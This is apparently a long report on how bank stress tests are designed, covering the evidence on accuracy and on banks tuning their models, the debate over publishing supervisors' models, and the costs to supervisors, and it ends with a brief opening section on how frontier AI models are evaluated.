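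The same method gave much weaker results for the EBA's 2011 test. The baseline projections were too optimistic, and the banks' estimated sensitivities explained the remaining differences poorly. Camara and colleagues link the improvement by 2014 partly to closer ECB checks and partly to new public funds for rescuing banks, which may make supervisors more willing to reveal bad news. Stronger checks are a plausible cause, but the 2011 data were also less detailed, which would make any backtest less accurate.

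Much of the evidence on supervisors' models comes from Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* (Kupiec, 2018) used the 2007–09 financial crisis as the stress scenario and compared how well different models forecast banks' performance. Some imitated CLASS, a Federal Reserve model that works from banks' overall accounts. The most accurate by far was a single equation estimated with Lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to the prediction.

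The models differed greatly in accuracy, but the usual statistics on how well a model fits past data did not show this. A supervisor could therefore choose a poor model, or approve a bank's poor model, even after a careful statistical review. Similarly, Gross and Población found that their optimistic and pessimistic equations passed the same tests.

Kupiec (2019), in *Stress testing and the representative bank model*, estimated one model for a representative bank and separate models for individual banks. He used the same statistical method each time, so only the data differed. Under the same scenario, the representative model's forecasts differed greatly from those of the individual models and from what actually happened to the banks.

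This is evidence against using a representative model as the only way to assess a particular bank. It does not show that banks' official submissions are accurate, because Kupiec built the individual models himself and had no stake in the results. The Federal Reserve's loan-by-loan models also use much more detail than a representative-bank model.

Models built for individual banks can also be inaccurate. Kupiec (2020), in *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, examined the assumption behind the IMF's tests that banks' performance moves closely with the economic variables in a scenario, and found that this link was weak at best in US data. He then built separate models for the 200 largest US banks and tested them on the financial crisis, and none was accurate by any absolute standard. If the link between the economy and bank losses is that weak, giving the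 modelling to someone else won't make the results accurate.

The ECB can also check its top-down model against the banks' projections. In November 2025 it ran the model on that year's scenario with a static balance sheet, to compare the results directly with the EBA's. Such a comparison can reveal a coding mistake or an assumption that needs explaining. But as in the IMF's comparisons, agreement is less reassuring because the two sets of results rely on shared data. Actual losses are a better test, and the ECB's comparison with past crises gives reason for caution about both sets of results.

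None of these studies compares official top-down and bottom-up results for the same banks with the losses that followed in a severe recession. They show that each design can produce informative results and large errors, but not which is more accurate overall.

### One shared error or many separate ones

For the banking system as a whole, it also matters whether the errors at different banks are related. If one official model underestimates losses on office loans, it does so at every bank that holds them. If 30 banks use 30 different models, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so part of the error will cancel out in the total.

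Suppose there are 30 banks of equal size, and each projection has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 percentage point of loans. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors at any two banks, and n the number of banks. The typical error in the average is then:

typical error in the average = 1 point × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

This is about 0.18 points if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and the full 1 point if they are perfectly shared (ρ = 1). A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.57 points, so nearly half the benefit of using many models disappears if they are moderately alike. Banks often learn from the same few recessions and use similar formulas, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

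The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If every bank's projection is 1 point too low, the average is 1 point too low however many banks there are. Comparing banks with one another would not reveal this, because no bank would stand out. In the two-bank example, A and B both reported 4, and a supervisor without a model of its own would have seen nothing odd. A common model avoids this kind of hidden optimism. If the supervisor finds a mistake in that model, one correction fixes the results for every bank.

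Shared errors can also come from the rules, no matter who runs the models. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* compares official tests with estimates from market data and finds that both predicted losses fairly well. But the official tests required too little capital because they used regulatory risk weights to set how much a bank needed after its losses. The shortfall was especially serious during the European debt crisis. The banks in the EBA's 2011 bottom-up test shared this weakness even though they ran their own models.

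A common model may also change what banks hold. In the theoretical model in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), the regulator sometimes mistakes a sound bank for a risky one. To avoid being misjudged, banks choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe, which makes the system less diversified.

Suppose an official model projects losses of 2% on one type of property loan when the true figure is 6%. Banks would need too little capital for those loans, so they would have a reason to make more of them. If 30 banks each moved 5% of their loans into that category, the model would understate losses on the moved loans by four percentage points. The total understatement would grow as the banks moved more loans, and the same slump would hit all of them.

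Dogra and Rhee's result is theoretical and does not measure how strongly real banks respond. Banks also choose loans for reasons other than the stress test, such as their customers and expertise. And a bottom-up test with strict common rules could push banks towards the same assets too. For example, the EBA's test prescribes losses on government debt, so any mistake in those losses would give all the banks the same incentive.

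## How can banks influence the result under each design?

A bank can improve its stress-test result without becoming safer. It can lower its estimate of losses on its existing loans, or move into loans whose losses the test underestimates. Lowering the estimate is easier in a bottom-up test, because the bank runs the model. In a top-down test, the bank has to change what it holds, and it needs to know something about the supervisor's model to choose which loans to move into.

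### Changing the model between tests

Banks revise their models for good reasons, such as better data or a new type of customer, so a revision that lowers projected losses is weak evidence that a bank is trying to influence the result. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) looked for a pattern across banks that these reasons would not explain. Both are Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity.

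They could not see the banks' models, so they estimated them from the projections that the EBA publishes, using the method that Camara and colleagues had developed for their backtest. For 50 banks that took part in both the 2014 and 2016 tests, they fitted an equation of this form:

log[loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)] = a + b × F

F combines the scenario's GDP growth, unemployment and inflation into one number for each country. The coefficient b measures how sensitive a bank's losses are to the economy, and a captures the general level of its losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the equation separately for each test, so they could calculate what a bank's 2014 model would have projected in 2016.

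Suppose a bank's 2014 model has a = −5 and b = 1, and the 2016 scenario gives F = 1. The right-hand side is −4, which corresponds to a loss rate of 1.8%. If the bank's 2016 model has a = −5 and b = 0.6, the loss rate is 1.2%. On €50 billion of loans, the new model lowers projected losses by about €290 million, although the loans and the scenario are the same.

The table shows total credit losses in the adverse scenario for each combination.

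| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

In both the 2014 and 2016 tests, the models banks used gave lower losses than their models from the other year would have. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been about a third higher. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), a shorter account by the same economists, puts the gap at 28%, which appears to be the same difference measured in logarithms.

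The banks that the new scenario would have hit hardest also changed their models most in their own favour. For each 1% that the scenario would have added to a bank's losses, model changes lowered them by about 1.4%. The benefit averaged 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, but 15% for the ten banks that gained most. At a bank with a CET1 ratio of 12%, a 15% benefit equals 1.8 percentage points of that ratio before tax.

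Two innocent explanations, that these banks had moved to safer borrowers and that the new models were better, don't seem to account for the pattern. It remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for each bank's risk-weight density, meaning its risk-weighted assets per unit of exposure. And when they fed in what the economy actually did from 2013 to 2016, the two sets of models predicted banks' loan losses about equally well.

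Investors also seem to have been sceptical. After the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices and the cost of insuring against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had lowered their projected losses more. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would let the banks pay out more to shareholders and leave less to protect lenders.

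### How well the finding holds up

Kok and colleagues repeated the analysis with confidential ECB data on 85 banks, including some outside the EBA's sample. They found the same pattern, and it was stronger among the banks in the EBA's sample, presumably because those banks rely more on their own models.

Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, had raised two objections that Kok and colleagues take seriously. The first is that the equation does not account for each bank's starting position. Suppose 3% of a bank's borrowers were defaulting each year before the 2014 test, and its model added 2 percentage points under stress. By 2016 the starting rate has fallen to 1%, so the same model projects 3% instead of 5%. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the bank had changed its model to get a better result.

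Kok and colleagues accept this in principle. They point out that the tests give only one snapshot every two years, which makes it hard to estimate how default rates move from their starting level. The constant *a* should absorb some of the difference between banks, but a change in *a* could then reflect a new starting level as easily as a new model.

Covas also objects that the published results already include supervisors' corrections, so a change between two tests might come from those corrections. The ECB researchers reran the analysis on banks' original submissions and report that their findings largely hold. Kok's slides, *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* (2018), give four versions of this check. The relationship had the expected sign in all four but was statistically significant in only two.

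The slides also contain a more damaging result. Kok reasoned that a bank trying to flatter its result would adjust b, its sensitivity to the economy, and so looked only at changes in b. The pattern was weaker but still present with the original three economic variables. It disappeared with five other combinations, which included variables such as property prices and bond yields, and in two of them it reversed. Kok sympathised with the idea that banks behave strategically but doubted that the evidence could support strong conclusions.

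Estimation errors could also produce part of the pattern, even if no bank had changed its model. The method divides the change in a bank's losses into parts due to the scenario, the loans and the model, so an error in one part creates an opposite error in another. Suppose a bank projects losses of €100 million in both tests on the same loans. If its estimated 2014 model implies that the new scenario should have raised losses to €120 million, the method attributes a €20 million cut to model changes. But if the true figure is €105 million, €15 million of that apparent cut is estimation error.

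Comparing banks' estimates with later defaults gives stronger evidence. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), whose work Niepmann and Stebunovs cite, studied German banks that began to use their own models to set risk weights. The banks' estimates were lower than actual default rates, and loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights but higher losses. The study shows that banks' models can err in ways that reduce the capital they must hold. It does not measure gaming of stress tests, because these models set capital requirements in ordinary times.

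### Does scrutiny make banks safer?

The ECB's checks correct some of the optimism in a bank's submission, and they may also affect how the bank behaves afterwards. To test for the second effect, Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks that the ECB tested in 2016 with 69 fairly large banks that were not in the test.

They measured risk by risk-weight density, comparing 2015 with 2017 and leaving out the year of the test. Suppose the density falls from 45% to 40% at tested banks and from 50% to 49.2% at untested ones. The estimated effect of the test is the difference between the two falls, 5 minus 0.8, or 4.2 percentage points, which is about what they found. On €100 billion of exposures, that would be €4.2 billion less in risk-weighted assets.

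Density fell more at tested banks under closer ECB scrutiny. At those that received more than the median number of flags from the ECB, it fell by 5.6 points more than at the other tested banks. It fell by a further 2.5 points at banks that still had flags to discuss in the third round. But the amount of capital at stake in the flags made no detectable difference. Perhaps having to answer many questions makes managers examine their lending more carefully, whatever the sums involved.

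On average, the tested banks seem to have reduced their risk, although Kok's slides raise the concern that banks might learn the supervisor's view, adopt similar models, then choose similar portfolios and take more risk.

The comparison has limits. The authorities mainly tested larger banks rather than a random sample, and size affects how a bank lends. Kok and colleagues found that risk in the two groups had moved in parallel before the test, and their result held when they compared more similar banks. However, the ECB directly supervises the tested banks, while national authorities supervise the others. If the ECB was also pressing its banks to cut risk in other ways at the time, such as by selling bad loans, some of the effect attributed to the stress test would be due to that pressure.

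Risk-weight density is also an imperfect measure of risk, because banks calculate some of the weights themselves. Density also fell for exposures with standard weights, so it is less likely that banks had only adjusted their formulas. Still, the study covers a single test, and its authors work for the institution whose checks they evaluated. It also does not measure whether the projections became more accurate. A bank could take less risk after one test and still submit a flattering forecast in the next.

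Supervisors may also scrutinise some banks more closely than others. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that banks with thin capital buffers tended to have more accurate models in 2016 than in 2014, while stronger banks' models tended to get worse. They suspect supervisors concentrated on the weaker banks. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it makes it easier for well-capitalised banks to understate their losses.

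### Should a supervisor keep its model secret?

In a top-down test, a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. For this reason, the Federal Reserve used to publish only a broad description of its models. From 2019 it released more equations and the losses its models projected on hypothetical portfolios, but it still withheld some details.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a bank may turn down good loans if it fears that the supervisor's model will misjudge them. Leitner and Williams (2020) built a theory of this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*.

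In their theory, a bank can buy a risky asset or a safe one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank wants to buy the risky asset however it would perform, because society bears part of any loss. If the regulator's estimate is below the pass mark, the bank must give the asset up and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

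When the model is secret, the bank weighs the chance of passing against the chance of failing. It buys the asset if

chance of passing × gain from the asset ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing

Suppose the gain is 10, and the model passes 80% of good assets and 30% of bad ones. If the regulator reveals the model's estimate in advance, the bank buys whatever would pass, including 30% of the bad assets. If the regulator keeps it secret, the bank's choice depends on its cost of failing. The table compares a bold bank, whose cost of failing is 10, with a cautious one, whose cost is 100. It also shows an easier test, which passes 95% of good assets and 60% of bad ones.

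| Asset and test | Bold bank: expected gain and cost | Cautious bank: expected gain and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good asset, normal test | 8 and 2, buys | 8 and 20, does not buy |
| Bad asset, normal test | 3 and 7, does not buy | 3 and 70, does not buy |
| Good asset, easier test | 9.5 and 0.5, buys | 9.5 and 5, buys |
| Bad asset, easier test | 6 and 4, buys | 6 and 40, does not buy |

With a secret model, the normal test works well for the bold bank, which buys only good assets, but the cautious bank buys nothing until the regulator makes the test easier. Neither test suits both banks. Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the right pass mark for each bank. But full disclosure can be better when banks differ enough and the regulator must treat them alike.

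A regulator can also reveal only part of its information, such as whether its estimate for an asset is above a certain level. A low estimate discourages the bank from buying the asset, but a high one encourages it to buy even if its own information suggests it shouldn't. In the published version of the theory, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a capital shortfall costs them little. They also warn that hypothetical portfolios like the Federal Reserve's could lead many banks to buy the same assets, because banks know how the test will treat those assets.

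The theory takes the accuracy of the regulator's model as given, so it leaves out one of the main arguments for publication, that outsiders might find mistakes and improve the model. It also assumes that banks can't learn about a model the regulator keeps secret. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), whom Niepmann and Stebunovs cite, found that projected losses in the US tests of 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. A bank could learn a lot about its next result from its last one. It would learn more from full documentation, such as how the model would treat a type of loan the bank had never made.

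### A published test that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to the investors who fund them. Before the financial crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a top-down stress test to help set their capital requirements. Both companies passed the test, and in September 2008 the government had to rescue them.

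OFHEO's test was the only earlier US attempt to tie capital requirements to a stress test. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes it as complex and fully disclosed. A later version of the study, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), calls it a "spectacular failure".

Frame and colleagues found two problems with how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, a central part of the companies' business. OFHEO never changed the model's equations or coefficients while the rule was in force, even though the mortgage market was changing. The fall in house prices in its scenario was also too mild.

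These two problems make each other worse. Suppose an old model projects that 3% of borrowers will default in the scenario and that the lender will lose 25% of each defaulted loan. The projected loss is 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.75% of the portfolio. Newer borrowers, who made smaller down payments, turn out to default twice as often. A deeper fall in house prices doubles the default rate again and raises the loss on each default to 40%. The actual loss is then 0.12 × 0.40, or 4.8%. On $1 trillion of mortgages, the test would project losses of $7.5 billion, but actual losses would be $48 billion.

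The case is better evidence about the effects of leaving a model unchanged than about the effects of disclosing it. Neither problem required Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to exploit the test, and a secret model would also have failed if OFHEO had left it unchanged for years. Publication may still have made matters worse, because the companies could see which loans were the ones whose risks an outdated model understated. The two studies' main findings do not depend on whether the companies took advantage of this.

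A model can be harder to update when it is part of a formal rule, as OFHEO's test was, because an agency cannot change a rule as easily as an internal spreadsheet. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve asked whether it should write its own models into its regulations instead of publishing documentation. That option would come closest to OFHEO's arrangement.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

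Large US banks had long complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve calculated the stress test results that affected their capital requirements. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve Board announced that it would seek comments on its models, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained that the opaque models produced volatile results. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, now the Board's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Board had acted only when a lawsuit was inevitable.

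On October 24, 2025, the Board voted six to one, with Michael Barr dissenting, for its proposal to publish the models in full and open them to comment (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025).

Part of the case for publication is accountability, because the test helps set a binding requirement and a bank can hardly contest a calculation it cannot see. In a paper for a 2019 conference on stress testing, Guynn argued that secrecy would eventually undermine the Federal Reserve's legitimacy and independence. Guynn would allow secrecy only to prevent a specific and serious harm, such as a financial panic, or to encourage banks to share confidential information voluntarily.

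Supporters also expect practical benefits. According to the Federal Reserve's proposal, a bank that knows how much capital each line of business will require can plan further ahead and may lend more. A Board member who backed the proposal said in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2025) that public comments would help the Board improve its models and scenarios.

By contrast, Barr (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosure would make the test weaker and less credible, because banks would game the published models and the Board was also choosing less conservative ones. Barr warned that the test could become an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort about the banking system. Some US lawmakers have also objected, and Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* likens their objection to a complaint about handing out the answers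 before an exam.

Both sides could be right about comments, which can correct genuine errors and still make the total loss estimate less accurate. Suppose a model covers ten types of loan. It overstates losses by $1 billion on each of five types and understates them by $1 billion on each of the other five, so the total is correct. Banks have good reason to report the overstatements, which hurt them, and little reason to mention the understatements. If the Federal Reserve fixes only what banks report, the total will be $5 billion too low. Academics and advocacy groups can look for the other five errors once the models are public, but they have fewer staff and less data than the banks.

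Rigidity is a separate risk. Daniel Tarullo, who guided the US test's development from 2009 to 2017, has argued that the test's benefits depend on its ability to change. The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Testing* (2024) replies to that argument. In February 2026, when the Board froze banks' capital buffers until it had considered comments on the models, Barr said the stagnation he had warned of was already happening.

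The freeze is weak evidence of a permanent problem, because the Board chose it and it covers the switch to a new system. Later rounds could still cause shorter delays. Suppose staff discover in March that losses on a fast-growing type of loan are likely to be twice what the model projects. If the correction counts as a material change, they must propose it, wait for comments and answer them before using it. The next test might well go ahead with the old model, and banks that read the proposal would know which loans would soon need more capital. They could make more of those loans in the meantime or cut back early.

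The Federal Reserve's proposal to move the test's starting date from December 31 to September 30 could limit one kind of gaming, because the test uses banks' balance sheets on that date. In the 2026 round, banks saw the proposed scenario in October 2025, more than two months before the starting date. Under the proposal, a scenario published in October would come too late for banks to rearrange their positions in response. They would still know the models, though, which change less from year to year than the scenario does.

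The Board adopted the final rules in September 2026, again by six votes to one. Two new provisions that Bowman highlighted came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, 鲍 reports. Barr still expects the changes to significantly weaken the test and, with it, the banks' resilience.

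It is too early to tell who is right. The fall in banks' capital in the June 2026 test was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). But that test mostly used the 2025 models, and strong bank income explains much of the result. The Federal Reserve has not yet set a buffer using models that have been through public comment, and banks need time to change their loan books.

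If banks gamed the model, the first signs would probably appear in what they buy. Lenders usually charge more for riskier loans, so the model may underestimate the risk of a loan with a high interest rate but a low projected loss. If large banks' holdings of such loans grew much faster after publication than those of banks outside the test, that would suggest the large banks were lending to suit the model.

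## What does each design cost, and what must the supervisor know?

The supervisor does most of the work in a top-down test, while the banks do most of it in a bottom-up test. A bottom-up test needs few resources from the supervisor only if the supervisor does little checking, because judging a bank's projection takes many of the same people, data and models as making one.

### Who pays for what

| Cost | Top-down test | Constrained bottom-up test |
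|---|---|---|
| Building and validating models | Supervisor | Every bank, plus the supervisor if it wants challenger models |
| Writing the rules | Supervisor, mainly for data reports | Supervisor, for data, methods, caps and floors |
| Supplying figures | Banks send data | Banks send data and projections |
| Checking | Supervisor checks the data | Supervisor checks data and projections, and banks answer its questions |
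| Trying another scenario | Supervisor reruns its models | Every bank reruns its models, and the supervisor checks the results again |

The Basel Committee found in its 2016 survey that top-down tests tend to take place more often. The resources needed to run another scenario may help to explain why. When auditors suggested in 2019 that the EBA add scenarios to its test, the EBA replied that several scenarios could be unmanageable without more resources.

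Banks need time to prepare for their first test, so the Bank of England gives any bank new to its full test at least 12 months' notice. In the *EBF statement on the 2016 European stress tests*, the European Banking Federation's chief executive called the exercise a major undertaking to which banks were devoting significant resources, but gave no figures. Many of the 54 banks surveyed by the Basel Committee had trouble keeping enough staff with the right skills. Banks that operate in several countries often need more staff, since they may face several supervisors' tests.

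Some of this spending would benefit large banks even if no supervisor asked for it, because they run internal stress tests anyway and could use a better record of past defaults in them. The official test adds only the cost of work a bank would not otherwise do, such as recalculating its results under a cap it considers unrealistic.

### The staffing figures from 2016

In the Basel Committee's survey of 31 authorities, 82% named resources among their three greatest obstacles to running supervisory stress tests. Validating results and models came second, at 43%, and data availability third, at 32%.

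Three authorities had more than 50 full-time equivalent staff working on stress tests, but most had far fewer. The larger teams consisted mainly of risk specialists and modellers, whose skills are often in short supply. About a tenth of the authorities used outside contractors or consultants, and those that did used few of them.

The Basel Committee reports that more than 250 full-time equivalents were directly involved in what was then the most recent EU-wide test. The figure comes from a discussion of authorities' resources, so it probably leaves out the much larger number of people at the banks. It can't be compared directly with the teams of 50, because many authorities take part in the EU-wide test and some of their work is coordination. Still, it shows that a test in which banks do most of the modelling can occupy many officials.

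These figures are a decade old, and the work has changed since. For example, European supervisors now project banks' fee and interest income themselves, so they do less checking and more modelling. The figures are better evidence of the kind of staff a test needs than of how many it needs today.

### Is a bottom-up test cheap for the supervisor?

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on the checks. The figures are invented and measure staff-years per test.

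In the top-down test, the supervisor spends 60 staff-years on its models and 0.5 on each bank's data. In a lightly checked bottom-up test, it spends 5 staff-years on rules and templates and 0.2 on each bank. Credible checks require another 30 staff-years for challenger models and raise the supervisor's time on each bank to 1.5. Each bank spends 3 staff-years on a top-down test and 20 on a bottom-up one.

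| Design | Supervisor's cost, 10 banks | Supervisor's cost, 50 banks | Total cost to 50 banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 65 | 85 | 150 |
| Bottom-up, light checks | 7 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Bottom-up, credible checks | 50 | 110 | 1,000 |

With light checks, the bottom-up test costs the supervisor very little. With credible checks, it costs less than the top-down test for 10 banks but more for 50. For 25 banks, both cost 72.5, which is 60 + 0.5 × 25 for the top-down test and 35 + 1.5 × 25 for the bottom-up test.

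The number of banks matters because a supervisor can apply a common model to one more bank at little extra cost, but someone has to question each additional bank's own projections. Very detailed official models, such as the Federal Reserve's loan-by-loan models, would raise the break-even point, and more complicated bank submissions would lower it.

A supervisor may be able to spread the cost of challenger models by also using them for other work. Mirza and Zochowski (2017), in *Macroprudential policy analysis and tools*, report that the ECB checked banks' figures with models it had developed to study the whole banking system. But the ECB still needed people who could build and run them.

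Banks' behaviour also affects the supervisor's costs. The ECB complained in January 2025 that some banks' projections in earlier tests had not been prudent enough, which forced supervisors to do extra checks. A bank may lose nothing by submitting an optimistic figure if the supervisor corrects it, but the supervisor has to pay for the checks that find it.

### What the auditors found at the EBA

The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) examines what happens when a coordinator has few staff for checking. The Court, which audits the EU's institutions, looked mainly at the 2018 test of 48 banks. It concluded that the banks' calculations remained to some extent a "black box" for the EBA.

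The EBA had about seven full-time equivalent staff for the whole exercise, about one for every seven banks. A large bank's templates could contain up to 900,000 data points. The staff ran automated checks for wrong signs, broken rules and unusual values, and passed any problems to the national supervisors or the ECB. The EBA relied on those authorities to judge the banks' models and follow up.

The EBA knew little about how thoroughly the authorities carried out these checks, and its manual for them was not binding. Authorities were supposed to obtain a note from each bank explaining its methods, but in the 2016 test these notes ranged from 11 to 180 pages. The Court's survey and interviews indicated that supervisors did not inspect the stress-test models in depth on site, and challenged a model only when its figures looked implausible.

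The European Court of Auditors also found that nobody had systematically measured how much the caps and floors changed the results. A reader of the published figures therefore couldn't tell whether a bank had a sound model or a poor one that the rules had corrected.

The EBA had legal powers to request information directly from banks, require supervisors to carry out specific reviews, and ask to join on-site inspections, but it never used these powers in the test. It had checked the banks' results itself only in 2011, with help from national and European experts.

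In its reply, printed with the audit, the EBA argued that its mandate gave it no specific responsibility for checking banks' results. This is compatible with the audit's position, since the regulation gives the EBA powers but does not oblige it to use them. The EBA also pointed out that more checking would cost more and could duplicate the supervisors' work.

The Court reported that a single on-site inspection can take more than 50 person-weeks. At that rate, inspecting each of the 48 banks once would take at least 2,400 person-weeks. That is about 53 years of work for one person working 45 weeks a year, or more than seven years for a team of seven. Inspecting a few high-risk banks would be more realistic, and the Court recommended choosing banks according to risk.

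The ECB had far more staff but faced a similar limit. It told the auditors that banks use many stress-testing models that supervisors don't monitor or approve, and that it didn't have the time or resources to check them all during a test. Instead, it challenged the models that produced implausible figures.

More money would not have solved the whole problem, because even a well-staffed team needs the authority to act on what it finds. The EBA's Board of Supervisors consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities whose checks the EBA would have to question. The Board had discussed a top-down test several times and rejected it by a large majority, most recently in December 2016. In the 2016 test, it also approved an exception to the rules that helped one large bank, despite concerns among EBA staff.

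The Court recommended that the EBA add a top-down approach and request more resources. The EBA accepted both recommendations but said that success depended on getting the resources.

### What a supervisor needs to know

The Basel Committee lists the skills that stress-testing staff need: credit risk, market risk, liquidity, capital rules, accounting, macroeconomics, supervision, modelling and project management. Few people have all of them, so authorities combine modellers with accountants, economists and supervisors who know particular banks.

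A top-down test needs enough modellers to produce a figure for every important item. A bottom-up test needs fewer people to write code but at least as much judgement, because the supervisor has to assess many different models. A reviewer of a projected loss rate has to know what range is plausible for those borrowers in that recession, and which facts about the bank would justify a figure outside that range.

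Automated comparisons can't replace this knowledge. In its 2018 statistical checks, the EBA treated all 48 banks as one group because the sample was too small to divide by type of bank. The auditors thought its search for outliers was of very limited use. The EBA replied that it had supplied some statistics by country where it could.

For example, suppose most banks in a test are mortgage lenders with projected losses between 1% and 4%. A credit card lender reports 3%, when similar card lenders would lose about 12%. An automated check for outliers would not flag the 3%, but it would have flagged an honest 12%. As the European Court of Auditors observed, a search for outliers can draw attention away from banks that should have been outliers but were not.

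An expert would notice the missing losses but would still need evidence to dispute the bank's figure. A challenger model gives an estimate for that type of portfolio, and past default data help defend the estimate when the bank objects.

The supervisor also has to check the projections' starting data. The auditors found a few cases in which a bank turned out to be short of capital soon after a test, under normal economic conditions. The EBA had relied on the banks' starting data, and replied that checking those data was the supervisors' job. Better recession models would not have revealed this kind of problem.

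### How each design builds skills

One aim of the EU-wide test is to make banks better at modelling their own risks. The EBA Banking Stakeholder Group's *Opinion Paper on Stress Tests* (2020), by a panel that advises the EBA on behalf of banks, consumers and others, says the bottom-up design gave banks a reason to invest in risk models. It also says supervisors came to understand those models better.

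UK banks have reported similar benefits. They told the Bank of England that its tests had helped improve their internal stress testing and data systems, so they could run their own tests more efficiently when conditions worsened.

The projections themselves also provide some evidence. The ECB reports in its *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) that banks had become better at modelling the risks of particular industries since the 2023 test, though many still used basic methods. The test is unlikely to be the only cause, because accounting rules also require banks to forecast losses.

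A bottom-up test can also reward a bank for not building a model, because a bank without a suitable credit model uses the ECB's benchmarks. If a bank's own model projects losses of 5% and the benchmark gives 4%, the bank gains by declaring its model inadequate. In 2018, the EBA did not know whether banks chose the benchmarks because their models were weak or because the benchmarks gave lower losses.

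As a remedy, the EBA Banking Stakeholder Group suggested requiring a bank to use a more conservative supervisory model if an inspection found clear weaknesses in its own. If the supervisory model gave 6%, the bank in the example would have a reason to repair its own model.

The ECB gives banks its benchmark loss estimates for each country and type of loan, but not the coefficients behind them, and some banks complained to the auditors that the benchmarks were a black box too. The EBA defended the secrecy partly by arguing that banks should develop their own models instead of trying to anticipate the supervisor's.

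In a top-down test, the supervisor's staff run the models, so they learn which data are unreliable, which assumptions most affect the result and how a small coding choice can change a bank's projected losses. Banks learn less because they mainly supply data. This is one argument for having the largest US banks run their own tests as well.

A supervisor that only reviews other people's models may gradually lose the ability to judge them. Experienced modellers leave, new kinds of lending appear, and the remaining staff have no estimate of their own to compare with the banks'. They might still notice a missing document or a broken rule, but they might struggle to tell whether a projected loss of 4% should be 6%.

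The audit of the EBA does not prove that this happens, because the EBA had no full top-down model to lose. But it shows that starting late is expensive. The EBA said that building one from scratch would require specialist expertise and possibly consultants, and that even a gradual start by 2022 would need early preparation.

A small authority can still learn to run a bottom-up test. In Mexico, a new team took over the banking commission's test in 2013. According to the Basel Committee, it quickly acquired the necessary skills, despite scarce resources and few staff. Detailed regulations also gave the supervisors of individual banks more reason to get involved, so the team did not have to rely only on its own specialists.

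### How cost has shaped recent tests

Supervisors as well as banks have complained about the cost. According to the European Court of Auditors, Danièle Nouy, a former head of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said the 2018 test was very expensive for the supervisor and did not yield enough new insights.

The Bank of England responded to a similar problem by running its full test every other year, which it called a "material efficiency gain". Some banks had questioned the need for an annual test and suggested that it might crowd out other work on risk. Many also found the 11-month timetable long but warned that a shorter one could reduce the quality of the results. The Bank of England kept the timetable.

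The Bank of England's cheaper desk-based tests suit familiar risks best. For a new risk, such as climate change, the Bank expects to benefit from the banks' participation because it has little earlier work to build on. An earlier exercise of this kind also exposed gaps in banks' data and models that a desk-based test might have missed.

For a geopolitical risk test planned for 2026, the ECB tried to save money by relying on reporting templates and structures that banks already had.

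The EBA expects its proposals to cut the number of data points by around 50% across regular reporting and the stress test combined, even after it adds some new ones. The smaller data request for the 2027 test should therefore not simply move the work into banks' regular reports.

The change could also make top-down modelling cheaper. Under the EBA (2026) proposal, regular reports would include some of the data that supervisors need for independent analysis, so supervisors would depend less on special requests. The savings would depend on how good the reports are. In the 2025 test, the ECB found that many banks still had difficulty combining data on individual loans, which the most detailed supervisory models need.

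## Who tests frontier AI models now: governments, developers or outside auditors?

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, while others measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within the limits its user has set. Developers, governments and outside firms all evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones, mostly with their own tests.

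Evaluating an AI model, like running a stress test, involves several jobs that different parties can do: picking the threat, designing the test, running it, grading it, publishing the result and acting on it. The evaluator gives the model a task and records what it does, so an evaluation doesn't need a formula to get from scenario to outcome the way a stress test does. But the outcome depends heavily on the test conditions.

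### Why elicitation matters

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability in a test. Evaluators may write better prompts, add tools such as a code editor, allow more computing time or train the model further. A model that fails without this help may still be able to do the task.

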